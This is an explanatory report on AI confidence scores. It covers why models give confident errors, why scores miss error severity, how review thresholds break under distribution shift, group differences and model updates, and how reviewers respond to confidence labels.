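This incentive explains why models answer when they should decline, but it doesn't by itself explain high confidence scores. A model could guess at everything and still give each guess a low score, which would usefully warn a reviewer. The incentive produces confident errors only if training a model to answer also raises its confidence scores. Some evidence suggests that later training has this effect. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues compared a Mistral model before and after training to follow instructions. Before that training,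 about 20% of the wrong answers had a certainty of 0.5 or more, and afterwards about 20% had 0.9 or more. But that training changes many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from rewards for guessing.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent, and declines if they aren't. These are the results on SimpleQA without a stated scoring rule, with the share of wrong answers worked out from the published scores:

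| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

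The check cannot remove an error that the model makes twice. Of the answers the models still gave, about 13% were wrong for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5, although each model had judged its two answers consistent.

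## Can a score tell a small error from a large one?

A score for whether an output is correct does not directly indicate how bad an error would be. So far, each wrong invoice total has counted as one error, whatever the amount. Suppose the company pays the totals as the system extracts them. If each of the 40 wrong totals that scored 0.95 is £0.10 too high, the company overpays by £4. If the system instead reads £1,250 as £12,500 on two of those invoices, and the other 38 totals are still £0.10 too high, the company overpays by £22,503.80.

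| | All 40 too high by £0.10 | Two of the 40 too high by £11,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 800 totals scored 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Brier score | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Loss from the 40 errors | £4.00 | £22,503.80 |

All these accuracy measures start from a mark of right or wrong, so they can't differ between the two cases. In the Brier score, for example, a total that is £11,250 too high adds 0.9025 to the sum, and so does one that is £0.10 too high. For a calibrated score $s$, the average loss per output is

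$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid S=s] = (1-s)\times\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid \text{wrong},\, S=s]$$

The score gives only the first factor, the probability of error, which is 0.05 for these invoices. The second factor, the average loss per error, is £0.10 in the first case and about £563 in the second. The average loss per accepted invoice is therefore half a penny in the first case and £28.13 in the second.

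A review threshold can direct reviewers to the errors that cost the least. Suppose the 80 wrong totals scored 0.60 are also £0.10 too high. A reviewer who checks all 200 invoices with that score will find two-thirds of the batch's errors but save only £8. The reviewer will miss the two tenfold errors, which are among the 800 totals that the system accepts.

Real scores may still be related to error severity, meaning how much harm or loss an error causes if nobody catches it. For instance, if faint decimal points both lowered the scores and caused tenfold errors, low scores would tend to go with large losses. But that relationship would be specific to one system and its documents, and someone would have to measure it.

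### Where the size gets lost

The usual ways of computing a confidence score all discard the size of a possible error, but at different steps. Averaging token probabilities, for example, ignores where in the output the doubt is. If a model wrote an invoice total as four tokens, one of them doubtful, and their probabilities averaged 0.87, the score would be the same whether the doubtful token held the thousands or the pence.

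The share of runs that agree does not depend on how much the other runs' answers differ. If four of five runs return £1,250.00, the score is 0.8 whether the fifth returns £1,250.10 or £12,500.00. Semantic entropy is 0.50 in both cases. The software has the fifth run's total but discards it when calculating the share that agree.

A probe learns from answers labeled right or wrong, so a trivial error and a disastrous one get the same label. Platt scaling also uses right-or-wrong labels. A developer could also ask the model how much harm a mistake would do, but someone would have to check that estimate separately.

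### What else could be true

The size of an error depends on what the right answer is. Suppose a system assesses two patients with chest pain and gives a pulled muscle a probability of 0.90 in both cases. It gives the remaining 0.10 to heartburn for the first patient and to a heart attack for the second. Both diagnoses have the same confidence score, even though missing a heart attack would be a larger error than missing heartburn.

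If treating heartburn as a pulled muscle rates 1 on a scale of harm, treating a heart attack as a pulled muscle might rate 100. The expected loss, which multiplies each harm rating by its probability, is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the first patient and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the second. Entropy, however, is 0.33 for both patients, because it depends only on the probabilities and not on which conditions have them.

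Numerical predictions have the same problem. Suppose two systems each estimate a repair bill at £1,250, and an estimate counts as correct if it is within £10 of the final bill. Each has a 90% chance of being correct. When the first system is wrong, it is £20 out. The second has a 9% chance of being £20 out and a 1% chance of being £11,250 out, because the final bill is £12,500. If we ignore differences of up to £10, the expected error is £2 for the first system and £114.30 for the second.

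A range might not reveal the difference either. For both systems, the final bill falls between £1,230 and £1,270 at least 99% of the time. The systems differ in the tail, the unlikely values far from the estimate, which both the score and the range leave out.

### When a full distribution is enough

If a system gives a probability for every possible answer, and someone has a table of what each mix-up costs, then anyone can calculate the expected loss of an output $a$:

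$$\text{expected loss}(a) = \sum_y p(y)\,C(a,y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the right answer is $y$, and $C(a,y)$ is the loss from using $a$ when the right answer is $y$. This calculation can also show that the most probable answer isn't the best one to act on. Suppose heart tests have a loss of 2 if the patient has a pulled muscle and 0 if the patient is having a heart attack. The second patient has a 0.9 probability of a pulled muscle, so testing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 10 for treating a pulled muscle.

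This works only if the list of possible answers includes every answer that matters. A system that can choose only between a pulled muscle and heartburn gives no probability to a heart attack. A model that writes free text usually has no such list.

The small probabilities also have to be accurate, and a calibrated top score doesn't ensure that. Suppose the correct probabilities for the second patient were 0.90 for a pulled muscle, 0.08 for heartburn and 0.02 for a heart attack. The top score would be just as accurate, but the expected loss would be 2.08 instead of 10.

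The probabilities of rare alternatives are especially hard to estimate. Two of the 800 high-scored invoice totals, or 1 in 400, are tenfold errors. Even if every run had that same chance of a tenfold misreading, five runs would produce none about 99% of the time. And if a model makes the same error in every run, the right answer may have almost no probability in its distribution, so the cost table can't help.

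The cost assigned to an error must also fit the particular case. An overpayment of £11,250 costs little if the supplier refunds it the next day, but a lot if the supplier has just gone bankrupt. Even when the probabilities and costs are accurate, the expected loss is only an average over similar cases, like a calibrated score.

### Putting a cost on each question

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a penalty for a wrong answer to each of 15,000 test questions. Half come from 17 existing tests in subjects such as medicine, law and programming. The other half lack information or rest on a false premise, so the right response is to decline or ask for clarification.

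Language models compared the questions in sets of four. In each set, they picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on the answer. Two models judged each set, and more models judged it if the first two disagreed. A statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model then combined the choices from 18,750 sets into one estimate of harm per question, so that even questions that never appeared in the same set could be compared.

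The penalties for wrong answers range from 0.07 to 104.7, with an average of 5.1. The researchers set the median at 2, so a wrong answer on a question with the median penalty loses twice as much as a right answer gains. They based this ratio on experiments in which people weighed losses of money about twice as heavily as gains.

To check the models' ranking, the researchers had 25 master's and doctoral students make the same kind of choices for 1,500 of the questions. The students' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models', where 1 would mean the same order. The agreement went beyond a shared view that, say, medical questions matter more than trivia. When the researchers shuffled the models' ranks among questions from the same source, none of 9,999 shuffles matched the students' ranking as well as the original did.

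This is decent evidence for the order of the questions, but not for the size of the gaps between them, and by these costs an error on the costliest question counts almost 1,500 times as much as an error on the cheapest. UtilityBench also assigns the same cost to every wrong answer to a question. On a question about a drug dose, an answer that is 5% too high costs as much as one that is ten times too high. The £0.10 error and the tenfold one would therefore have the same cost if both were answers to the same question.

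### Same number of errors, different cost

Lei and colleagues then tested 20 models. A model earned 1 point for a right answer or for declining an unanswerable question. It lost 2 points for declining an answerable question, and a wrong answer lost it the number of points set for that question. The overall measure, UtilityAUC, resembles the area under the risk-coverage curve. At each possible cut-off, it keeps the responses with the highest confidence scores and replaces the rest with refusals. It then averages the points over all cut-offs. The result ranges from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best.

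GPT-5.6 Sol answered the largest share of answerable questions correctly (75.0%) but ranked 14th by UtilityAUC. Gemini 3.6 Flash came first with 61.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62.4% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash declined 91.9%, which explains much of the difference in rank. The ranking was fairly stable when the penalty for declining an answerable question was between 0.5 and 4, but it changed a lot at penalties of 16 or more, where models that answer more often did better.

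The researchers stress that models with nearly the same accuracy can have quite different utility. In one of their examples, Qwen3.5 Plus answered 61.0% of answerable questions correctly and had a UtilityAUC of 0.757, while Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 60.6% correctly and had a UtilityAUC of 0.820. But the published rates imply that Qwen3.5 Plus gave about 2,550 wrong answers on the whole test and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 1,670, so much of the gap in UtilityAUC could come from the number of errors rather than their severity.

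Another pair of models in the same results separates the two better. These figures, as shares of all 15,000 questions, follow from the published rates:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 33.0% | 33.8% |
| Wrong answers | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| Declined, unanswerable | 38.2% | 37.1% |
| Declined, answerable | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| UtilityAUC | 0.668 | 0.717 |

The counts are nearly the same, so the lower utility of Claude Haiku 4.5 must come from wrong answers on questions where errors do more harm. Someone who saw only the counts would have no reason to prefer either model.

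Two errors by GPT-5.6 Sol show the range of costs. The first question describes a woman whose hands tremble and asks for the best treatment, without giving the cause of the tremor. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended propranolol, and the question's cost is 14.56. The second question asks about the body symmetry of an obscure species, given only a fact about its cells. GPT-5.6 Sol called the species asymmetrical, and the question's cost is 0.91. Each counts as one wrong answer, although the first question's cost is 16 times the second's.

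Lei and colleagues also prove that measures that count answers only as right or wrong can miss such differences. Suppose two systems give the same answers, including a small error and a large one. The first system gives the large error the lower score, and the second swaps the two scores. Their accuracy and risk-coverage curves are identical because the swap changes only which error ranks lower. UtilityAUC is higher for the first system, which would withhold the large error sooner.

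### Adding confidence to the test

The main comparison used only two scores, 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal. The researchers also tried self-reported confidence with five models on 3,000 of the questions, and UtilityAUC rose by 0.056 to 0.065 for every model. The gain was smaller, 0.029 to 0.043, when the prompt also told the models to decline if unsure, probably because refusals already reflect some of the same doubt. Token probabilities, which the researchers tested on two small models, also helped. Agreement between runs made little difference or lowered UtilityAUC.

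These gains don't show that confidence is lower for more serious errors. With only two scores, all the answers tied. Any score that ranks right answers above wrong ones will raise UtilityAUC, even if it is unrelated to how serious the errors are.

Under this scoring, as under the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, a model should need more confidence to answer when an error costs more. Because declining an answerable question costs 2 here, a model should answer one with an error cost of $L$ if its chance of being right is at least

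$$\frac{L-2}{1+L}$$

At the median cost of 2, this threshold is zero, so the model should always answer. At a cost of 104.7, it should answer only if it is at least 97% likely to be right.

Lei and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash across subjects and found that each was about as ready to decline when errors would have minor consequences as when they would have serious ones. They also told four models to consider the consequences of a wrong answer before responding. Compared with no instruction, this raised UtilityAUC by 0.144 and 0.103 for two of the models, but by only 0.012 and 0.004 for the others. For three of the four, a plain instruction to decline when unsure worked better.

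### Do low scores go with costly errors?

If costly errors tended to have low scores, a review threshold would catch them even though the score doesn't measure cost. Some results in Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, seem to support this. Their classifiers made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an online comment is toxic, whether a turkey in a barn is injured, or whether a patient has high blood pressure. Each case had its own cost. For comments and turkeys, the cost came from the votes of several people:

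$$\text{cost} = \left|\log\frac{\text{yes votes}+1}{\text{no votes}+1}\right|$$

The penalty for an error is 2.40 when all ten people agree and 0.34 when they split six to four, so an error on the clear case counts about seven times as much. For blood pressure, the penalty was the distance from the 130 mmHg threshold. For plant photographs that the classifier had to sort into wild and cultivated, a language model rated how clear each case was.

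The classifiers made most of their errors on cases where a mistake mattered little. One of them got 5.3% of the comments wrong, but its error rate was only 1.8% when each comment was weighted by how much a mistake on it would matter. Kang and Mussmann then recalculated this weighted error using only the cases with the highest confidence. It generally fell as they kept fewer cases, on all four real datasets and on an artificial one.

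A threshold therefore tends to reduce average loss, but it can do so even if the score is unrelated to the size of the errors. Suppose all 120 wrong invoice totals are £0.10 too high. The average loss is 1.2p per invoice if the system accepts everything, and 0.5p if it accepts only the 800 totals scored 0.95. The loss falls because a smaller share of the accepted totals is wrong, while each error is still £0.10. With the two tenfold errors, the average loss rises from £22.51 to £28.13 per accepted invoice, although the error rate falls just as before.

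The costs in this study also measure how clear-cut a case is, and confidence partly measures the same thing. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested three small language models on scoring educational assessments, and all three reported lower confidence where human raters had disagreed. Claude Haiku's confidence averaged 0.83 on those decisions and 0.91 on unanimous ones. Gemini Lite's averaged 0.980 and 0.994, a gap too small for most reviewers to notice. Kang and Mussmann's definition of cost therefore made some link between confidence and cost likely.

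That link may even be unhelpful for a reviewer. Kang and Mussmann note that the cases their models classify confidently are those where people agree and an error would be serious. High-scored outputs are wrong less often, but their errors might be more serious when they do occur.

Agreement among annotators is also only a rough proxy for harm. A veiled threat may do more harm than a mild insult, but if annotators all agree that the insult is toxic and disagree about the threat, an error on the threat is counted as smaller. Kang and Mussmann warn that ambiguous cases may be difficult because they affect groups that few annotators belong to. They recommend using measured consequences, such as legal liability, where these exist.

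Language models were a poor substitute for the human votes. Costs based on a model's ratings correlated only weakly with costs based on people's votes, at 0.09 for 500 comments and 0.25 for 300 pictures of turkeys. The model was rating how clear each case was within a single task. The correlation in UtilityBench is much higher, at 0.71, but it comes from a different task, in which several models compared the possible harm of errors on very different questions.

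Giving costly cases more weight in training didn't reliably help either. It lowered the cost-weighted error by 14.5% for turkeys, raised it by 6.6% for plants, and changed it little for comments and blood pressure. The error fell by 20% on the artificial data, where the input almost completely determined the cost. Kang and Mussmann suggest that such training works to the extent that a model can predict the cost from the input. An invoice may show that the amount is large, but it doesn't show how badly the system will misread the amount.

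### Grading errors by harm

Some researchers grade errors directly instead of inferring their severity from votes. Lonkar proposes five classes of error in financial documents, from cosmetic errors (C0) to errors with safety, compliance or legal consequences (C4). The class depends on how people will use the field. A wrong date might be C2 in a search index but C4 if it determines a filing deadline, so the same misreading with the same confidence score can belong to different classes at two companies.

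An organisation could give each class a weight and calculate a weighted error rate, but correct low-weight fields can then hide errors in high-weight ones. Suppose each document has one payable amount with a weight of 20 and 80 descriptive fields with a weight of 1. A system that gets every amount wrong and everything else right has a weighted error rate of 20%, which looks better than the 24% of a system that gets every amount right but 24 descriptive fields wrong in each document. Lonkar therefore also sets a separate limit on the error rate for each critical type of field.

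*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed results for financial documents. It tested 13 systems that turn page images into text, using 859 pages on which experts had marked 9,481 important facts, such as amounts, dates and currencies. Copying "(1,200)" as "1,200" counted as an error, because the brackets mark a negative number.

Small differences in the text could mean large differences in the facts. On one common measure of word overlap, Qwen3.5-397B scored 98.12% and Llama 4 Maverick 98.00%, but Qwen got only 89.7% of the facts right, compared with 96.9% for Llama. Another system, MinerU2.5, got 98.8% of the numbers right but only 54.1% of the monetary units. If "million" becomes "thousand", every digit can be correct while the amount is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

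For six of the systems, financial experts also reviewed about 50 pages each. An error was critical if it affected one of the marked facts, and non-critical if it affected something else, such as punctuation or the surrounding text:

| System | Pages with any error | Pages with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.0% | 15.7% |
| MinerU2.5 | 67.6% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 86.3% | 17.6% |
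| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 3n | 92.2% | 74.5% |

DeepSeek-OCR and GPT-5 made errors on nearly the same share of pages, but GPT-5 made critical errors on more than three times as many. A perfectly calibrated score for "this page has no errors" would average about 0.14 for DeepSeek-OCR and 0.12 for GPT-5. A reviewer comparing those averages would see almost no difference between the systems.

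He et al. classify errors by the kind of fact that is wrong, not the size of the error, so a ten-pence error and a tenfold error in the same amount are both critical. They didn't test confidence scores.

A few studies of clinical text grade harm more directly. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, of which only one analysed the possible harm to patients from a model's errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, though a low average can still include a few dangerous errors.

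*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* used a three-point scale, from not harmful to highly harmful, for stroke treatment recommendations. A scale like this is easier to use than exact values where nobody can quantify harm. But it doesn't show how many slightly harmful recommendations would be as bad as one highly harmful one, so calculating an expected loss from it requires adding weights.

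### The missing test

A direct test would grade a large set of wrong outputs by the harm each would cause, then check whether the worst errors have lower scores than the mild ones. The machine-learning literature seems to contain no such test, although research in medicine or translation may. Without such a test, a reviewer has no good evidence that a high score makes a severe error less likely than a mild one.

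Liu and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They found that an AI judge's accuracy at the same confidence differed between types of hallucination. But the type of hallucination doesn't determine its severity, since a fabricated fact can be trivial or dangerous. Repeating the analysis with severity classes would show whether a score of 0.95 is as reliable for a payable amount as for a line of description. Lonkar recommends reporting calibration separately for each class.

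Both tests need many outputs, because severe errors are usually rare. A random check of 100 of the 800 accepted invoices would have a 77% chance of missing both tenfold errors, and if it missed them, the estimated loss would be a few pounds at most. Lonkar calculates that someone would have to check about 2,995 critical fields without finding any errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. The number needed in practice would be higher, because errors often occur together.

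## Does a review threshold set on one kind of work hold on another?

A review threshold set on one kind of work often doesn't hold on another. With a threshold of 0.90, the system accepts 800 totals from the invoice batch, and 5% of them are wrong. If the organisation keeps that threshold for invoices from new suppliers, the base rate may differ, as may the scores that right and wrong totals receive and how well those scores rank right totals above wrong ones. Researchers use "distribution shift" to mean any such difference between the data used to set up a system and the data it processes later.

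A lower base rate is enough to let more errors through. Suppose the new invoices are harder, so that only 700 of 1,000 totals are right instead of 880. The system still gives 0.95 to the same share of right totals (760 of 880, or 86.4%) and the same share of wrong ones (40 of 120, or a third). It then accepts about 605 right totals and 100 wrong ones. If $\pi$ is the base rate, and $T$ and $F$ are the shares of right and wrong outputs that score above the threshold, the error rate among accepted outputs is

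$$\frac{(1-\pi)F}{(1-\pi)F+\pi T} = \frac{0.30\times 0.333}{0.30\times 0.333+0.70\times 0.864} \approx 0.14$$

So the error rate nearly triples, from 5% to 14%, although the threshold and the AUROC are the same as before.

The scores can also change while the base rate stays at 0.88. If a new document format raised every score of 0.60 to 0.92, the system would accept everything, including all 120 errors. The order of the scores would stay the same, so raising the threshold to 0.93 would send the same totals to review as before. If instead 88% of the totals were right at both scores, no threshold would help.

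| Change | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | AUROC | Lowest error rate any threshold can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 40 (5%) | 0.77 | 5% |
| Base rate falls to 0.70 | 705 | 100 (14%) | 0.77 | 14% |
| Scores of 0.60 become 0.92 | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 0.77 | 5% |
| Scores no longer rank totals | 800 | 96 (12%) | 0.50 | 12% |

### Six unfamiliar sets of questions

In practice, a change in the kind of work usually involves all three. Alves and Vermeersch applied their probe, without retraining it, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, on subjects including biomedical research, film plots and school textbooks. The language model got 65% of these questions right, compared with 81% of the original ones.

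The probe still ranked answers fairly well. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 over all the answers together, or 0.82 averaged across the six datasets, and it ranked answers better than the other seven methods on every dataset. The threshold held up less well. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 95% to 88%, so the error rate more than doubled. A new threshold, chosen on the new answers, restored 95% accuracy but accepted only 20.7% of the answers instead of 62.1%. Even 20.7% is a best case, because the researchers chose and tested the threshold on the same answers. None of the other methods could accept more than 0.4% at that accuracy.

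Alves and Vermeersch say that their data don't separate the effect of the base rate from that of the shift in scores, but their published rates allow a rough calculation. On the original questions, 76% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones passed the threshold of 0.5. With those shares and a base rate of 65%, about 89% of accepted answers would be right, so the lower base rate explains nearly all of the fall to 88%. The shift in scores reduced the share of right answers that passed from 76% to 63%, which left more correct work for reviewers.

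The lower base rate probably explains most of the lost coverage too. At the original 97% threshold, the same calculation gives 32% coverage and 93.5% accuracy. Reaching the 95% target would require a higher threshold, so the lower base rate alone would have cut coverage from 62% to less than 32%.

The averages hide large differences between the datasets. These are the probe's results at the threshold of 0.5:

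| Dataset | Base rate | AUROC | Share of right answers accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationExtraction | 82% | 0.90 | 94% | 94% |
| BioASQ | 73% | 0.78 | 75% | 85% |
| TextbookQA | 62% | 0.82 | 21% | 89% |
| DuoRC | 60% | 0.82 | 50% | 86% |
| RACE | 50% | 0.82 | about 50% | about 80% |
| DROP | 50% | 0.76 | 48% | 75% |

TextbookQA and DuoRC have nearly the same base rate and the same AUROC, yet the threshold accepted 21% of the right answers on one and 50% on the other. On DROP, where many questions require comparing dates or numbers, a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong. Someone who knew only the overall figure of 88% would not expect either result.

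### High scores on three tests

An audit from September 2026 found similar variation in a commercial product. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, gave Jev, the decision model from the moderation tests, ten sets of multiple-choice questions. For three of them, they compared the error rates of answers to which Jev gave a probability of 0.9 or more:

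| Questions about | Answers scored 0.9 or more | Wrong among them | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 848 | 3.9% | 85.2% |
| Computer security | 550 | 7.5% | 63.4% |
| Research papers | 21 | 38.1% | 40.2% |

The last figure comes from eight errors in 21 answers, with an interval from 21% to 59%. If scores of 0.9 or more are calibrated, at most 10% of the answers should be wrong, and even the low end of the interval is twice that. The other two rates are compatible with calibration, but the difference between them still matters for a threshold. An organisation with an error limit of 5% would meet it on the biology questions and exceed it on the computer security questions.

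When a smaller share of answers are right, lower scores can partly make up for it. If Jev had scored right and wrong answers on computer security the way it did on biology, about 12% of its high-scoring answers would have been wrong. The actual rate was lower because Jev gave high scores to only 28% of the computer security answers, compared with 67% on biology.

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares also worked out what Jev's separate "confidence" field contains. It is the top probability $p$, rescaled according to the number of options $n$:

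$$c = \frac{p - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

A confidence of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.90 with two options and 0.82 with ten. If a developer sets a threshold on this field and later adds options to the question, answers with a lower probability will pass the same threshold.

### Groups within the same work

A threshold can also hold on average but fail for part of a batch. Suppose 700 of the 800 accepted invoice totals come from one-page invoices, of which 2% are wrong, and 100 come from longer invoices, of which 26% are wrong. That makes 14 + 26 = 40 errors, or 5%. If the next batch of accepted totals has 500 from one-page invoices and 300 from longer ones, it contains 10 + 78 = 88 errors, or 11%, even though the error rate for each kind of invoice is the same.

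Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily help the group with the lowest accuracy. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Stricter thresholds raised average accuracy on all five, but on a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose. On a set of sentence pairs, accepting only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

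Jones and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid in X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead. It can then give wrong answers with high confidence for patients who have fluid but no tube, who may be the ones still waiting for treatment. Jones and colleagues got much better results by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before applying any threshold. Stricter thresholds then helped all the groups. But this method requires someone to identify the groups in the training data.

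The same threshold can also accept a much larger share of requests in one language than in another. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 requests like those made to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted. With a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's model handled 59% of requests automatically in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It correctly recognised a question about the time in all three languages, but with probabilities of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

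Lower accuracy in other languages is only part of the reason. Among requests that a model got right in both languages, the English version passed the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model. A calibration check would have missed the problem with OpenAI's model, because its ECE in every language was within 1.8 points of its ECE in English. The models got at most 8.2% of the requests they accepted wrong in any language, but many people had to wait for human review even though the model had understood their request correctly. This happened with 32% of all Swahili requests, compared with 22% of English ones.

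Setting a separate threshold for each language didn't remove the gap with English. When Yao and colleagues fitted each threshold to an error limit of 5%, average coverage in the other languages was still 17 to 19 points lower than in English. Translating the requests into English first worked better, cutting the gap on correctly answered requests to about one point at a threshold of 0.9, and the gap at the 5% limit to between 7 and 14 points. Translation changes the model's input, so unlike a new threshold, it can improve how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

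Separate thresholds can still protect groups from excess errors, but the model may answer fewer questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of questions changed, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. Thresholds set by group and difficulty eliminated the violations for two of the three models on one of the two tests, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

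### After a model update

The work can stay the same while the model changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same instructions. These scores are quality ratings, not probabilities of being correct, but a threshold on them can fail in similar ways.

Each update changed the scores in a different way. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, so most of the change was a shift of the scale. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than Gemma 3 had, and it also ranked them differently. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although the reasons it wrote were still specific to each proposal.

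Only the overall shift in scores after a model update is easy to correct. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear correction fitted to all the scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. After an update, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. Some of that turnover also occurs when the same version scores everything twice, but the updates added 12 to 35 percentage points.

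Zhang and Yang suggest running a test of about 200 calls before putting a new model version into use. The test checks first whether the scores still distinguish good proposals from bad ones, then whether the order has changed, and finally whether the scale has moved. When they tried this on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test indicated that the scores needed recalibration. The two versions placed 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off before recalibration, and still 19% afterwards.

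Two model updates can have similar effects for different reasons. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked models to rate scientific papers and estimate each paper's percentile. Claude Opus 4.6 rated papers 3 rather than 2 if it placed them above the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions had cut-offs between the 52nd and 58th. Two versions of Gemini had nearly the same cut-off (60th and 62nd), but the older one placed the typical paper at the 75th percentile and the newer one at the 56th or 57th.

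An organisation may not know that a model has been updated. The OpenAI model in the language study, for example, had a name without a version number. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of marked items and rerunning the model on them whenever the provider, version or settings change. Doing this on a regular schedule as well can reveal unannounced changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends recording the threshold and model version with each reviewed sample, so that someone can later tell a model update from a change in the work.

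### What monitoring and recalibration can repair

Monitoring only the scores takes the least work, but it can miss a rise in errors. In the first example, where the base rate fell to 0.70, coverage dropped from 80% to 70%, which someone could notice without marking any invoices. But when the mix of invoices changed, the system accepted 800 totals both times, while the errors among them rose from 40 to 88. Detecting this requires checking accepted outputs, and Alves and Vermeersch recommend regularly reviewing a fraction of the high-scoring ones. Outputs below the threshold get checked anyway, but those checks don't reveal the error rate above it.

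Small changes in the error rate take longer to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 14%, a reviewer needs to check roughly 65 accepted outputs. For a rise from 5% to 7.5%, the reviewer needs to check nearly 700, and the system keeps accepting errors at the higher rate in the meantime.

If only the base rate has changed, recalibration is simple. The odds that an output is right change by the same factor at every score:

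$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

A score of 0.95 on an invoice total originally meant odds of 19 to 1 that the total was correct. With the base rate of correct totals down from 0.88 to 0.70, the odds become about 6 to 1, so the corrected score is 0.86. In Platt scaling, this correction changes only the constant $b$. The scores again give the probability that a total is correct, but none reaches the threshold of 0.90 any more, so the reviewer has to check all 1,000 totals.

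A new threshold also needs some margin. In the language study, thresholds were fitted to land right at the 5% limit on 500 marked requests per language, so they exceeded it on other requests about half the time. A stricter procedure accepts a threshold only if it is 90% certain to stay within the limit. It found an acceptable threshold in 87% of cases for Microsoft's model, 78% for Perplexity's and 18% for OpenAI's.

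If the scores no longer rank right totals above wrong ones, recalibration can't restore the ranking. The organisation then needs another source of scores, such as a probe trained on marked outputs from the new suppliers.

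## What do reviewers do when they are shown a score?

Reviewers usually rely more on an AI system's output when its score is high and less when it is low. That helps when the score is reliable, but reviewers may also accept a wrong output because its score is high (over-reliance) or reject a correct one because its score is low (under-reliance). In several experiments, people who saw a score were better at judging when to rely on the AI, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

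### High labels and low labels

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured both mistakes in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026). In their study, 184 people worked on 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered a puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion that appeared to come from an AI system, with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that half were right. In a pilot study, people solving the puzzles alone got only about 26% right.

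For over-reliance, the researchers took the cases where a participant was right at first and the suggestion was wrong, and compared how often participants lost the right answer with how often they kept it. For under-reliance, they took the cases where the participant was wrong and the suggestion was right, and compared how often participants stayed wrong with how often they corrected themselves. A value of 1 means that both outcomes were equally common:

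| Confidence label | Right answer lost after wrong advice, against kept | Still wrong after right advice, against corrected |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

By these figures, participants gave up roughly one in three of their right answers when wrong advice had a high confidence label, and one in eight when it had a low one. But the low label also made them less likely to take good advice. They corrected only about one in seven of their wrong answers when the right suggestion had a low label, compared with two in three when it had a high one.

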